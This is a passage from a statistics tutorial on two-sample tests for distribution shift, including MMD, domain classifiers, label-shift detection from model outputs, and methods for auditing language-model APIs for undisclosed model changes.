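We take four patients from each side of the example in which every KS test fails. The source patients are at (0,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (1,1), and the target patients are at (0,1), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,0). These eight points form 28 pairs, with four at distance 0, sixteen at distance 1 and eight at distance √2, so the median distance is 1 and σ = 1.

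| Kind of pair | Squared distance | Similarity | Pairs within source | Pairs within target | Pairs between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Points that differ in one measurement | 1 | 0.3679 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Points that differ in both | 2 | 0.1353 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average similarity within the source is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.1353)/6 ≈ 0.4236, and it is the same within the target. The average between the two is 0.3679. The estimate of MMD² is therefore

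0.4236 + 0.4236 − 2 × 0.3679 ≈ 0.111.

The KS statistic for each measurement is exactly zero.

An estimate of 0.111 is hard to interpret without a null distribution. In theory, n times the estimate approaches a weighted sum of chi-squared variables under the null hypothesis, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the weights depend on the unknown distribution and on the kernel. They recommend a permutation test as simpler and, with careful programming, faster. The analyst computes all the similarities once, and each shuffle only changes which of them count as "within" and which as "between". The median heuristic is compatible with this procedure because shuffling does not change the median distance in the pooled data.

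There are only 70 ways to divide eight points into two groups of four, so we can check them all. Twenty-two of them give an estimate of at least 0.111, so the p-value is 22/70, or 0.31. The test does not reject the null hypothesis, because eight points are too few. With 20 patients on each side in the same pattern, the estimate rises to 0.354, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gives a value that large.

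### The cost of MMD and cheaper versions

MMD compares every input with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size. The hospital's 1,200 cases form about 719,000 pairs, while 10,000 images on each side form about 200 million. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests only up to 1,000 target images. Gretton and colleagues also offer a version that uses far fewer pairs, so its computation grows linearly with the sample size. It extracts less information from each input, but when data are plentiful it can use more inputs to reach a given power with less computation.

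Another method, *random Fourier features*, approximates the kernel. Kernels like the Gaussian, which depend only on the difference x − x′, equal the average of cos(ω · (x − x′)) over random frequencies ω. The analyst draws R frequencies and replaces each input with a list of 2R sines and cosines. The squared distance between the source's average list and the target's approximates MMD², and the computing time grows in proportion to R times the sample size.

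How large R must be was unclear until *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) analysed the power of this test. If R stays fixed, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which power stays close to alpha however large the sample, because the few waves miss the difference. If R grows with the sample, even very slowly, power approaches one against every fixed difference. When the distributions are smooth enough, a suitable R matches the best possible detection rate of the full test in less than quadratic time. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a modified MMD test whose exact version requires even more computation.

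The choice of kernel still matters when the statistic is faster to compute. A Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference, but with a limited sample it mainly detects differences at a scale close to its bandwidth. In many dimensions, most pairs of inputs are about the same distance apart, so their similarities are nearly equal and the statistic carries little information about whether the distributions differ. Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel tests are known to lose power sharply as the number of dimensions grows.

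Kernel tests have the advantage of needing only a measure of similarity between inputs, not a list of numbers for each one. Gretton and colleagues used this to build the first two-sample tests for graph data, and kernels that compare strings make such tests possible for text.

### The domain classifier

A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the distributions are the same, no model can do this better than chance on new data. Koch and colleagues used this kind of test on retinal photographs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the procedure in five steps in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*.

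1. Take equally many source and target inputs, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out part. This is the test statistic.
5. Compare the accuracy with its null distribution. If the null is true, each held-out prediction is like the toss of a fair coin, so the number of correct answers among n follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

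A one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the classifier gets at least 59 of 100 held-out inputs right, or 527 of 1,000. An accuracy of 55% is therefore clearly significant with 1,000 inputs but not significant with 100. Rabanser and colleagues use a two-sided test, which requires 61 and 532. The one-sided test makes more sense because a classifier that has found a real difference should do better than chance.

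A classifier's accuracy can be misleading when the two samples differ in size. With the hospital's 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones, a classifier that always answers "source" would be right 83% of the time without learning anything. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues avoid this in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (2021) by averaging the error rates on the two samples, so that the chance level is one half whatever the sample sizes.

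Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects the shift with probability

Φ((ε√n − 0.822)/√(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard normal curve below t. For a true accuracy of 55%, the power is about 26% with 100 held-out inputs and 94% with 1,000.

Training the classifier takes most of the computation. Checking its accuracy takes one pass through the held-out inputs, so the method suits large samples. The test can detect any difference the chosen model can learn, including complicated patterns in images or text if the model is a neural network. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a classifier test to distinguish conference papers on different topics. The analyst can also see where the distributions differ by looking at the inputs the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence,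 which a p-value alone does not reveal.

### When accuracy is a good proxy

Kim and colleagues proved that the power of the accuracy test approaches one as the data grow, provided the classifier's true accuracy stays above one half by a fixed amount. This holds for any type of classifier and any number of dimensions. The difficulty is therefore in the training, since the test won't detect a difference that the classifier fails to learn.

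Suppose two normal distributions have the same covariance but different means, and the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the sample size. A test based on the accuracy of a linear classifier then has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.564, compared with the best test for this problem, so it needs about 1.8 times as much data for the same power. The accuracy test did relatively better on distributions with heavier tails.

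Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the analyst can describe the expected difference precisely, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and structured, such as photographs of two species of beetle, and nobody can say in advance what the difference would be. Their comparison of power covers only normal distributions and a related family that can have heavier tails, so this advice rests partly on their intuition and on experiments in follow-up papers.

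### From accuracy to a witness function

A test based on classifier accuracy loses power because accuracy rounds each prediction to "source" or "target". A prediction of 99% then counts the same as one of 51%, and the predictions close to a guess add noise.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are equally common in the source and target, and the classifier gives them probabilities close to one half, equally often above and below. Of the remaining 10%, half are four times as common in the source and half are four times as common in the target. The classifier correctly labels 80% of these inputs and 50% of the others, so its accuracy is 53%. By the formula above, a test based on accuracy needs about 1,700 held-out inputs to detect this shift with 80% power. A test that compares the average predicted probability in the source and target needs only about 170, because predictions near one half contribute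 almost nothing to it.

Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, built a test on such averages. A *witness function* h turns each input into a single number that tends to be higher for the source than for the target. After learning h on the training part, the analyst computes on the N held-out inputs

T = √N × (average of h over source − average of h over target)/σ,

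where σ is the estimated spread of the difference in averages, scaled by √N. Since T compares two averages, it closely follows a standard normal distribution under the null in large samples, and the one-sided test rejects at the 0.05 level when T exceeds 1.645. The power is about Φ(√N × SNR − 1.645), where the *signal-to-noise ratio* SNR is the true difference in averages divided by σ. The best witness function is therefore the one with the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

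Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) proved in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that labelling source inputs 1 and target inputs 0 and minimising the squared prediction error, weighted for unequal sample sizes, yields the function h with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio. When the samples are equal in size, h(x) is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that input x came from the source. An ordinary domain classifier estimates this probability, so an analyst can improve the accuracy test by averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. To get a p-value, the analyst can shuffle the held-out values of h without retraining or rerunning the model.

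*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) follows the same two stages, learning a witness on one part of the data and running a one-sided test on the other.

### Deep kernels

Liu and colleagues showed that the accuracy test is a form of MMD whose kernel depends only on whether the classifier assigns both inputs to the source. MMD then equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half. They therefore asked whether a richer learned kernel would do better.

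Their motivating example has nine clusters of points. The clusters have the same centres in source and target. In the source they are all round, and in the target each is stretched in its own way. A Gaussian kernel judges distance the same way everywhere, so it needs many samples to notice this. Liu and colleagues instead use a kernel that can behave differently in different regions:

k(x, x′) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(x′)) + ε] × q(x, x′).

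In this formula, φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a small learned number between 0 and 1. The factor q keeps the kernel value small for inputs that are far apart, even if the network maps them to similar features. The ε term makes the kernel characteristic even if the network discards information, so a poorly trained network can reduce the test's power, but the test can still detect any difference between the distributions given enough data.

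Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ. In large samples, this ratio largely determines the test's power. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by ten would increase MMD² without changing the test.

1. Split the source and target samples. On the training parts, repeatedly draw small batches, compute the ratio and adjust the network to increase it.
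2. Freeze the kernel. Compute MMD² on the held-out parts and run a permutation test.

The published algorithm computes its p-value as b/B. Phipson and Smyth's argument applies here too, so (1 + b)/(1 + B) is safer.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new photographs in the same way. With 1,031 held-out images from each, the deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of repetitions, compared with 32% for a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth. The second phase still takes time quadratic in the sample size, but training took most of the running time, and the total was about the same as for the classifier tests.

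### What the data split costs and buys

All the learned tests set aside part of the data for training. Without this split, the false-alarm guarantee would fail. A flexible classifier can memorise 200 inputs and separate them perfectly even when source and target are identical, so its accuracy on those inputs is not evidence of a shift. When the training and held-out parts are independent, the learned function does not depend on the held-out inputs, so the ordinary permutation argument applies. Retraining the model after every shuffle would avoid the split, but a test with 999 shuffles would then require 1,000 rounds of training.

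Training on part of the data leaves a smaller sample for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a power of 94% for a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% and 1,000 held-out inputs. If half of those inputs had to go to training, the power would fall to about 72%. More training data usually raises the accuracy, so the best split balances accuracy against the size of the test sample. Most researchers use equal halves. Liu and colleagues derived a bound on power that assumes perfect training. The bound is highest when the share of data used for training shrinks as the total grows.

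Some methods reduce the loss from splitting the data. A deep-kernel test uses the training half only to choose the kernel, then uses only the held-out half to find where source and target differ. Kübler and colleagues' witness test uses the training half to learn the whole witness function, so the held-out half is needed only to estimate that function's averages on source and target. A very specific function may fit quirks of the training half, so they recommend cross-validation within that half. Choi and Kim describe another option, combining MMD tests with several kernels on the full data. This requires no split, but the analyst must choose a good set of kernels in advance.

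Learning is unnecessary when the analyst already knows what to look for. In their paper on automated testing, Kübler and colleagues give an extreme case: a classical t-test is the right choice for one-dimensional, normally distributed data that can differ only in their mean. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also point out that monitoring with a domain classifier requires retraining it for each new batch of target data, whereas KS and chi-squared tests can reuse the same stored reference sample each time with almost no computation.

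## What changes when the data tested are a model's own outputs?

A classifier with ten classes reduces each input, however large, to ten probabilities or a single predicted class. Testing these outputs avoids most of the difficulties of high-dimensional data and takes little extra computation, because the deployed model already produces them. The hospital's test of the flag rate worked this way. But a model discards most of the information in its inputs, so a test of its outputs can miss a shift that changes only the discarded part.

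### Black-box shift detection

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows when a test on predicted classes loses no information about a shift in the true classes. In its example, a clinic trains a model in August to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays, and 0.1% of the training patients have the disease. In January, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. The clinic wants to know whether pneumonia has become more common, but it has no confirmed diagnoses for the new patients.

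Their method, *black-box shift detection*, needs only the model's predictions and rests on three assumptions:

- The shift is a label shift, so p(x ∣ y) stays the same.
- Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The classifier's *confusion matrix* C is invertible. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier predicts class i for a case of class j. Invertible means that different class frequencies always lead to different frequencies of predictions.

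Under these assumptions, the class frequencies are unchanged exactly when the distribution of predicted classes is unchanged. Let ŷ be the predicted class, and read p(y), q(y), p(ŷ) and q(ŷ) as lists with one frequency per class. The proof takes three lines:

1. The prediction depends on the label only through x, and p(x ∣ y) is unchanged, so p(ŷ ∣ y) = q(ŷ ∣ y). Both equal C.
2. Adding up over the classes gives p(ŷ) = C p(y) and q(ŷ) = C q(y), and therefore q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = C (q(y) − p(y)).
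3. Because C is invertible, the left side is zero exactly when q(y) − p(y) is zero.

A two-sample test on the predictions therefore also tests whether the class frequencies have changed, and it needs no target labels. The reference predictions must still come from held-out cases.

### Weaker classifiers and blind spots

Suppose a classifier correctly flags 80% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of patients without it. If the disease becomes more common, rising from 10% of patients to 30%, the share of flagged patients rises from

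0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 26% to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 38%.

This example uses the same numbers as the earlier flu example, with the classifier in place of the cough. When the disease rate rises by 20 percentage points, the rate of positive predictions rises by only 12, because the change is multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. The next table shows how this affects a test at the 0.05 level with 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones.

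| True positives, false positives | Flagged in source | Flagged in target | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 10% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 80%, 20% | 26% | 38% | about 92% |
| 60%, 40% | 42% | 46% | about 18% |
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The classifier does not have to be accurate. One that flags 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy is wrong most of the time, but its flag rate falls by the same 12 points. For a given change in the disease rate, the size of the movement depends on the difference between the classifier's flag rates for the sick and the healthy. An analyst can also calculate the disease rate from the flag rate. If a classifier flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, a flag rate of 38% implies a disease rate of (0.38 − 0.20)/0.6 = 30%.

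Lipton and colleagues suggest judging a classifier by the smallest singular value of its confusion matrix. The matrix multiplies the size of any difference in class frequencies by at least this value, which is 0.6 in the example. The analyst can estimate it from labelled source data before monitoring begins.

One test of the method used the MNIST digits, with a share of the fives removed from the source data and the target left complete. With no fives removed, the p-values were uniform, as they should be without a shift. With half of them removed, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. With 80% removed, a network trained for one pass through the data gave a much weaker test than the same network after five passes. The confusion matrix after one pass also had a smaller minimum singular value.

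If a classifier cannot tell two classes apart, the factor is zero. This happens, for example, when a model that sorts patients into flu, cold and healthy is as likely to give any particular prediction to a flu patient as to a cold patient.

| | Flu patients | Cold patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted flu | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Predicted cold | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| Predicted healthy | 10% | 10% | 90% |

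Suppose 30% of source patients have flu, 10% have a cold and 60% are healthy, while in the target 10% have flu, 30% have a cold and 60% are healthy. In both, the model predicts flu for 21% of patients, cold for 21% and healthy for 58%. A test on these predictions therefore raises an alarm with probability at most alpha, even with a million patients. It can still detect an increase in the combined share of flu and cold.

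A label shift can leave a model's output distribution unchanged even when no two classes have identical outputs. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition for ruling this out, which is that the classes' output distributions must be linearly independent. If the output distribution for class 3 is an even mixture of those for classes 1 and 2, moving ten percentage points from each of classes 1 and 2 to class 3 has no effect on the overall distribution. Merging the confused classes makes the confusion matrix invertible again, but the analyst can then estimate only their combined frequency.

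### Without the label-shift assumption

Even if the shift is not a label shift, an alarm is still evidence that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change without changing the output distribution. Lipton and colleagues note that equal output distributions guarantee only that the classifier assigns the same share of inputs to each class. The inputs within a predicted class can change in any way, and movements between predicted classes can cancel out.

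For example, suppose the disease rate rises from 10% to 30% while a new scanner lowers the classifier's true-positive rate from 80% to 40% and leaves its false-positive rate at 20%. The flag rate is then 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 26%, the same as before. The share of all patients who are sick and unflagged has risen from 2% to 18%, but no test on the predicted classes can detect this at any sample size.

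The label-shift assumption can also lead an analyst to misread a correct alarm. If the disease rate stays at 10% but a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 33.3%, the flag rate is again 38%, and the backward calculation wrongly gives a disease rate of 30%. To check the assumption, Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source cases to match the estimated class frequencies, so that sick patients count three times as much as before. The analyst then uses a kernel to compare the reweighted images with the target images. A large remaining difference means that label shift describes the change poorly. Because this check uses the images as well as the predictions, it can reveal a change that does not show up in the predictions.

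Despite these blind spots, researchers test outputs because real samples are limited in size, and a test on a trained model's few outputs often detects a shift with fewer examples than a test on thousands of pixels. Among the representations that Rabanser and colleagues compared, a classifier's probabilities worked best overall.

### Probabilities or predicted classes

Most classifiers compute a *softmax vector*, a list of one probability per class, and predict the class with the highest probability. A test can use either the vectors (soft predictions) or the predicted classes (hard predictions). The soft prediction determines the hard one, so any shift in the hard predictions is also a shift in the soft ones, but some shifts appear only in the soft ones.

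The choice between hard and soft predictions matters most for rare classes. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and an X-ray shows a faint shadow in 70% of these patients and 10% of the others. The probability of disease is then 0.07/0.16, or about 44%, for a patient with a shadow and about 4% for a patient without one. Since neither exceeds 50%, a model that gets these probabilities exactly right never predicts the disease. If the disease rate rises to 30%, the model still labels every patient "healthy", so a test on its labels can't detect the change. But the share of patients with a score of 44% rises from 16% to 28%, and a test on that share with 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones detects the change about 97% of the time. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues recommend soft predictions when a confusion matrix is not invertible.

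Garg and colleagues measured a similar loss when estimating how much the class frequencies have changed. An estimator that uses each case's calibrated probabilities had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix method, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the gap to information the confusion matrix discards. Their experiments concern estimation, but a detection test on hard predictions discards the same information.

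Soft predictions also have drawbacks. An analyst who runs one KS test per class has to correct for the number of classes, which matters when there are a thousand. The probabilities can also change when no decision does, for example when a new camera makes the model slightly less confident about every image. Hard predictions are therefore reasonable if the analyst cares only about decisions and the model predicts every class fairly often.

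### Testing a language model with fixed prompts

Monitoring a classifier means holding the model fixed and testing whether the inputs have changed. With a *language model*, a system that generates text in response to a written prompt, one can instead hold the inputs fixed and test whether the outputs have changed. Many people use such models through an *API*, an interface that receives a prompt and returns a completion. They cannot see which model runs behind it, but they can send the same prompts in March and in June. Since the inputs are identical, a difference in the completions means that the system has changed.

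The null hypothesis is that p(y ∣ x), the distribution of completions y given a prompt x, is the same in both samples. This kind of null is hard to test when inputs are continuous, because they never repeat. Here the user chooses a short list of prompts and sends each one many times, so shuffling the sample labels within each prompt gives a valid test.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe how a user can compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones, or with those from a reference copy of a model whose weights (learned parameters) are public. A provider's version may differ from the reference because the provider has quantized the weights (stored them with fewer digits) to cut costs, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) or watermarked its text.

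### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the simplest test, sending one prompt twice and comparing the answers, would fail. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and usually draws each token at random according to a list of probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable token.

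Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that APIs give varying answers even at temperature 0. Its explanation, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change how the computer rounds intermediate results. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

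Operators can remove this variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic serving made its software 34.35% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for the version from Thinking Machines Lab. A single different answer at temperature 0 would then prove that something had changed. If serving is not deterministic, the null hypothesis of identical outputs is false even when nothing has changed, and a test would eventually reject it for every such API.

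The null hypothesis has to be that the reference outputs and the new outputs have the same distribution, and the test needs repeated samples of both to estimate how much an unchanged system's outputs vary. The timing of the samples also matters. If the user collects the reference outputs at night and the new outputs at the busiest hour, the difference in server load alone could cause an alarm.

### Comparing whole completions

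Gao and colleagues use MMD with a kernel that counts the positions where two completions of the same prompt have the same token. The kernel is zero for completions of different prompts. If each word is a token, "take two tablets daily" and "take one tablet daily" match in two of four positions.

With this kernel, the MMD compares how often each token appears at each position. It cannot detect a change that affects only which tokens occur together, as in the earlier example of two measurements that always agree in the source and never in the target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel does not distinguish all distributions, but they chose it because kernels that do can need far more data. For example, one such kernel counts only exact duplicates, and a small sample of long completions may contain none.

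In their main simulations, each test used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. The test compared an average of 10 completions per prompt from each of the two models, with up to 50 tokens per completion. They had the reference weights, so they could estimate the null distribution by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, but much lower power against weights stored with 16 bits instead of 32, a change that hardly affects the text.

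The test could detect fine-tuning even when the training data were unrelated to the prompts. After one pass through 1,000 programming examples, it distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original on the Wikipedia task more than half of the time. A short, fixed list of prompts can therefore reveal changes made for other purposes. The list is not guaranteed to reveal every change, though, and a provider could treat some prompts differently from others.

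Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Both 32-bit and 16-bit weights are in common use, so they wanted to accept either. Their null was that the endpoint matched at least one of these references, and they rejected it only if both p-values fell below 0.01. This rule lowers power, but it keeps the false alarm rate at 1% or less, because if an endpoint matches a reference, the p-value for that reference falls below 0.01 with probability at most 0.01.

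The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could alter the outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and that the company did not see the results before publication.

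### Comparing log-probabilities

Reading whole completions is too expensive for hourly monitoring. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead use *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These contain more information per token than the text does. About 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return log-probabilities.

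These numbers fluctuate from request to request. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, the log-probability of each token moved around a stable average. They therefore treat each returned value as a draw from a distribution and run a permutation test:

1. Send the prompt "x" to each side several times, ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.
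2. Average the values for each token on each side. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences. This is the test statistic.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two sides to obtain the p-value.

If two tokens have averages of −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.62 and −1.10 after, the statistic is (0.12 + 0.10)/2 = 0.11. The published p-value formula is b/B, so Phipson and Smyth's correction applies here too.

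To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding noise. They mixed the test prompts with unrelated requests to imitate a busy server, and each test used ten samples per prompt from each side of the comparison. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

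Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for comparing scores on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so it is uncertain which is more accurate. A year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

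Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule: the statistic had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule has no stated false-alarm rate, and nobody could check the alarms. Two of the providers they contacted declined to share details, and two did not reply. The method does not show whether a new model or new hardware caused a change, and it misses changes that appear only after the first token.

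### Prompts on the border between two answers

Even when an endpoint returns only text, a user can monitor it with few tokens by choosing the right prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first output token.

How useful a model's outputs are for detecting a change depends on the temperature T. A model gives each token a score, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small update to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probabilities change from 50% each to about 50.25% and 49.75%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At temperature 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so nearly every answer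 is the same token. If one token was clearly ahead before the update, the model gives the same answer before and after it at this low temperature, and a test cannot detect the update. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio tends to zero for prompts with a single top token, and to infinity for prompts whose top tokens are tied, under almost every small change.

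Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and varying server load make them common in practice. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Their method therefore uses the variation that makes a test of identical outputs unreliable. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among 1,000 prompts.

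The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears on one side and never on the other. If an unchanged model has k tied tokens, with n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm probability is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ¹ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ².

Suppose two tokens are tied as a model's most likely answer, and a test reports a change when 50 reference answers include both tokens but 3 new answers are all the same. If nothing has changed, the test still raises a false alarm 25% of the time, because three fair coin tosses agree that often. Using six new answers would lower this rate to about 3%. The test would almost never miss a change that breaks the tie, since all 50 reference answers would have to be the same token by chance.

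To use fewer requests, Chauvin and colleagues combine five border inputs with three new answers each. For each input, they compute the difference between the token frequencies in the reference answers and the new answers, then average the five results. If the reference answers are split evenly between two tokens, this difference is 0.5 when the three new answers agree and about 0.17 when they do not. A model that has lost all its ties always gives an average of 0.5. An unchanged model does so only if the three new answers agree by chance for all five inputs, which has probability 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

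On a wider version of the same benchmark, this method had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, even when run at temperature 0 to make it cheaper, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also tested 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI, the provider of one of the eight, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests from one Mistral model to another.

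| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must return | Text | Log-probabilities | Text at temperature 0 |
| New answers per test | About 10 for each of 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens each | 10 for one prompt, one token each | 3 for each of 5 prompts, one token each |
| Cost of hourly tests for a year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |

### What counts as the same model?

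These methods detect any systematic change, including changes a user might consider harmless. This is often acceptable for monitoring over time, since the user can investigate an alarm. Accusing a provider of selling a different model requires a more carefully chosen null hypothesis.

A dishonest provider may also try to avoid detection. Sending one prompt ten times is unusual, so a provider could recognise the test and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and draw the repeated samples from their own reference copy of the model. For each prompt they generate many local answers, score them by how unexpected their words are to the reference copy, and rank the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. Their test had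 more power than an MMD test with the same number of API requests. It requires public weights and matching settings, such as the temperature.

Honest providers often do not use matching settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that they choose their own temperatures, add hidden instructions and penalise repeated words, usually without documenting it. The appropriate null is then that the claimed model produced the answers under any one of many legitimate settings. Their method has three steps:

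1. Measure how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, in standard deviations above what the model would expect of its own text.
2. Find the one temperature at which the answers are unsurprising on average. This absorbs changes that affect all answers, such as an unusual temperature setting.
3. Count the answers that are still more than 3 standard deviations too surprising. Compare the count with the highest threshold that any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations requires.

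The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints that served the advertised model. When a cheaper model secretly answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was an older version of the same model, for which power ranged from 0 to 69% depending on the provider and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD test and the rank test to the same set of legitimate configurations, and both had zero power against the 10% substitution. They had to adapt both methods, but they also found no power in a check with ten answers per prompt, which is closer to the original MMD design. This result is consistent with the high power that Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues reported, because those tests had a narrower null to reject. Allowing for more legitimate variation raises the threshold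 for an alarm, and the earlier statistics do not separate that variation from a few substituted answers.

Which endpoints fail an audit also depends on which configurations the auditor accepts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that penalise repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. These failures are false alarms only if the user regards a model with extra instructions as the same model.

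Passing a test does not prove that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. For one service, the test distinguished its versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a failure to reject as certification, since the test covers only the samples it compared.

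### Finding out how the outputs differ

A rejection by any of these tests shows that two systems differ, but a user usually wants to know how. One solution is to test interpretable features. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured properties such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They ran a KS test on each property and combined the results with either the Bonferroni correction or Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Three p-values of 0.06 are not significant after Bonferroni, but Fisher's method gives a combined value of about 0.01. However, Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, and features of the same text are often related.

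This approach can find only the differences that the researchers thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose the differences, with the aim of finding side effects of a developer's deliberate changes to a model.

1. Group the prompts by topic, and collect answers from the original and the modified model to each prompt.
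2. Split the prompts in each group into two parts. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first part, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give this description to another language model, together with single answers to the held-out prompts, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores from 0 to 100 how well each answer fits one side of the description.
4. Test whether the scores separate the two models, using a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores.

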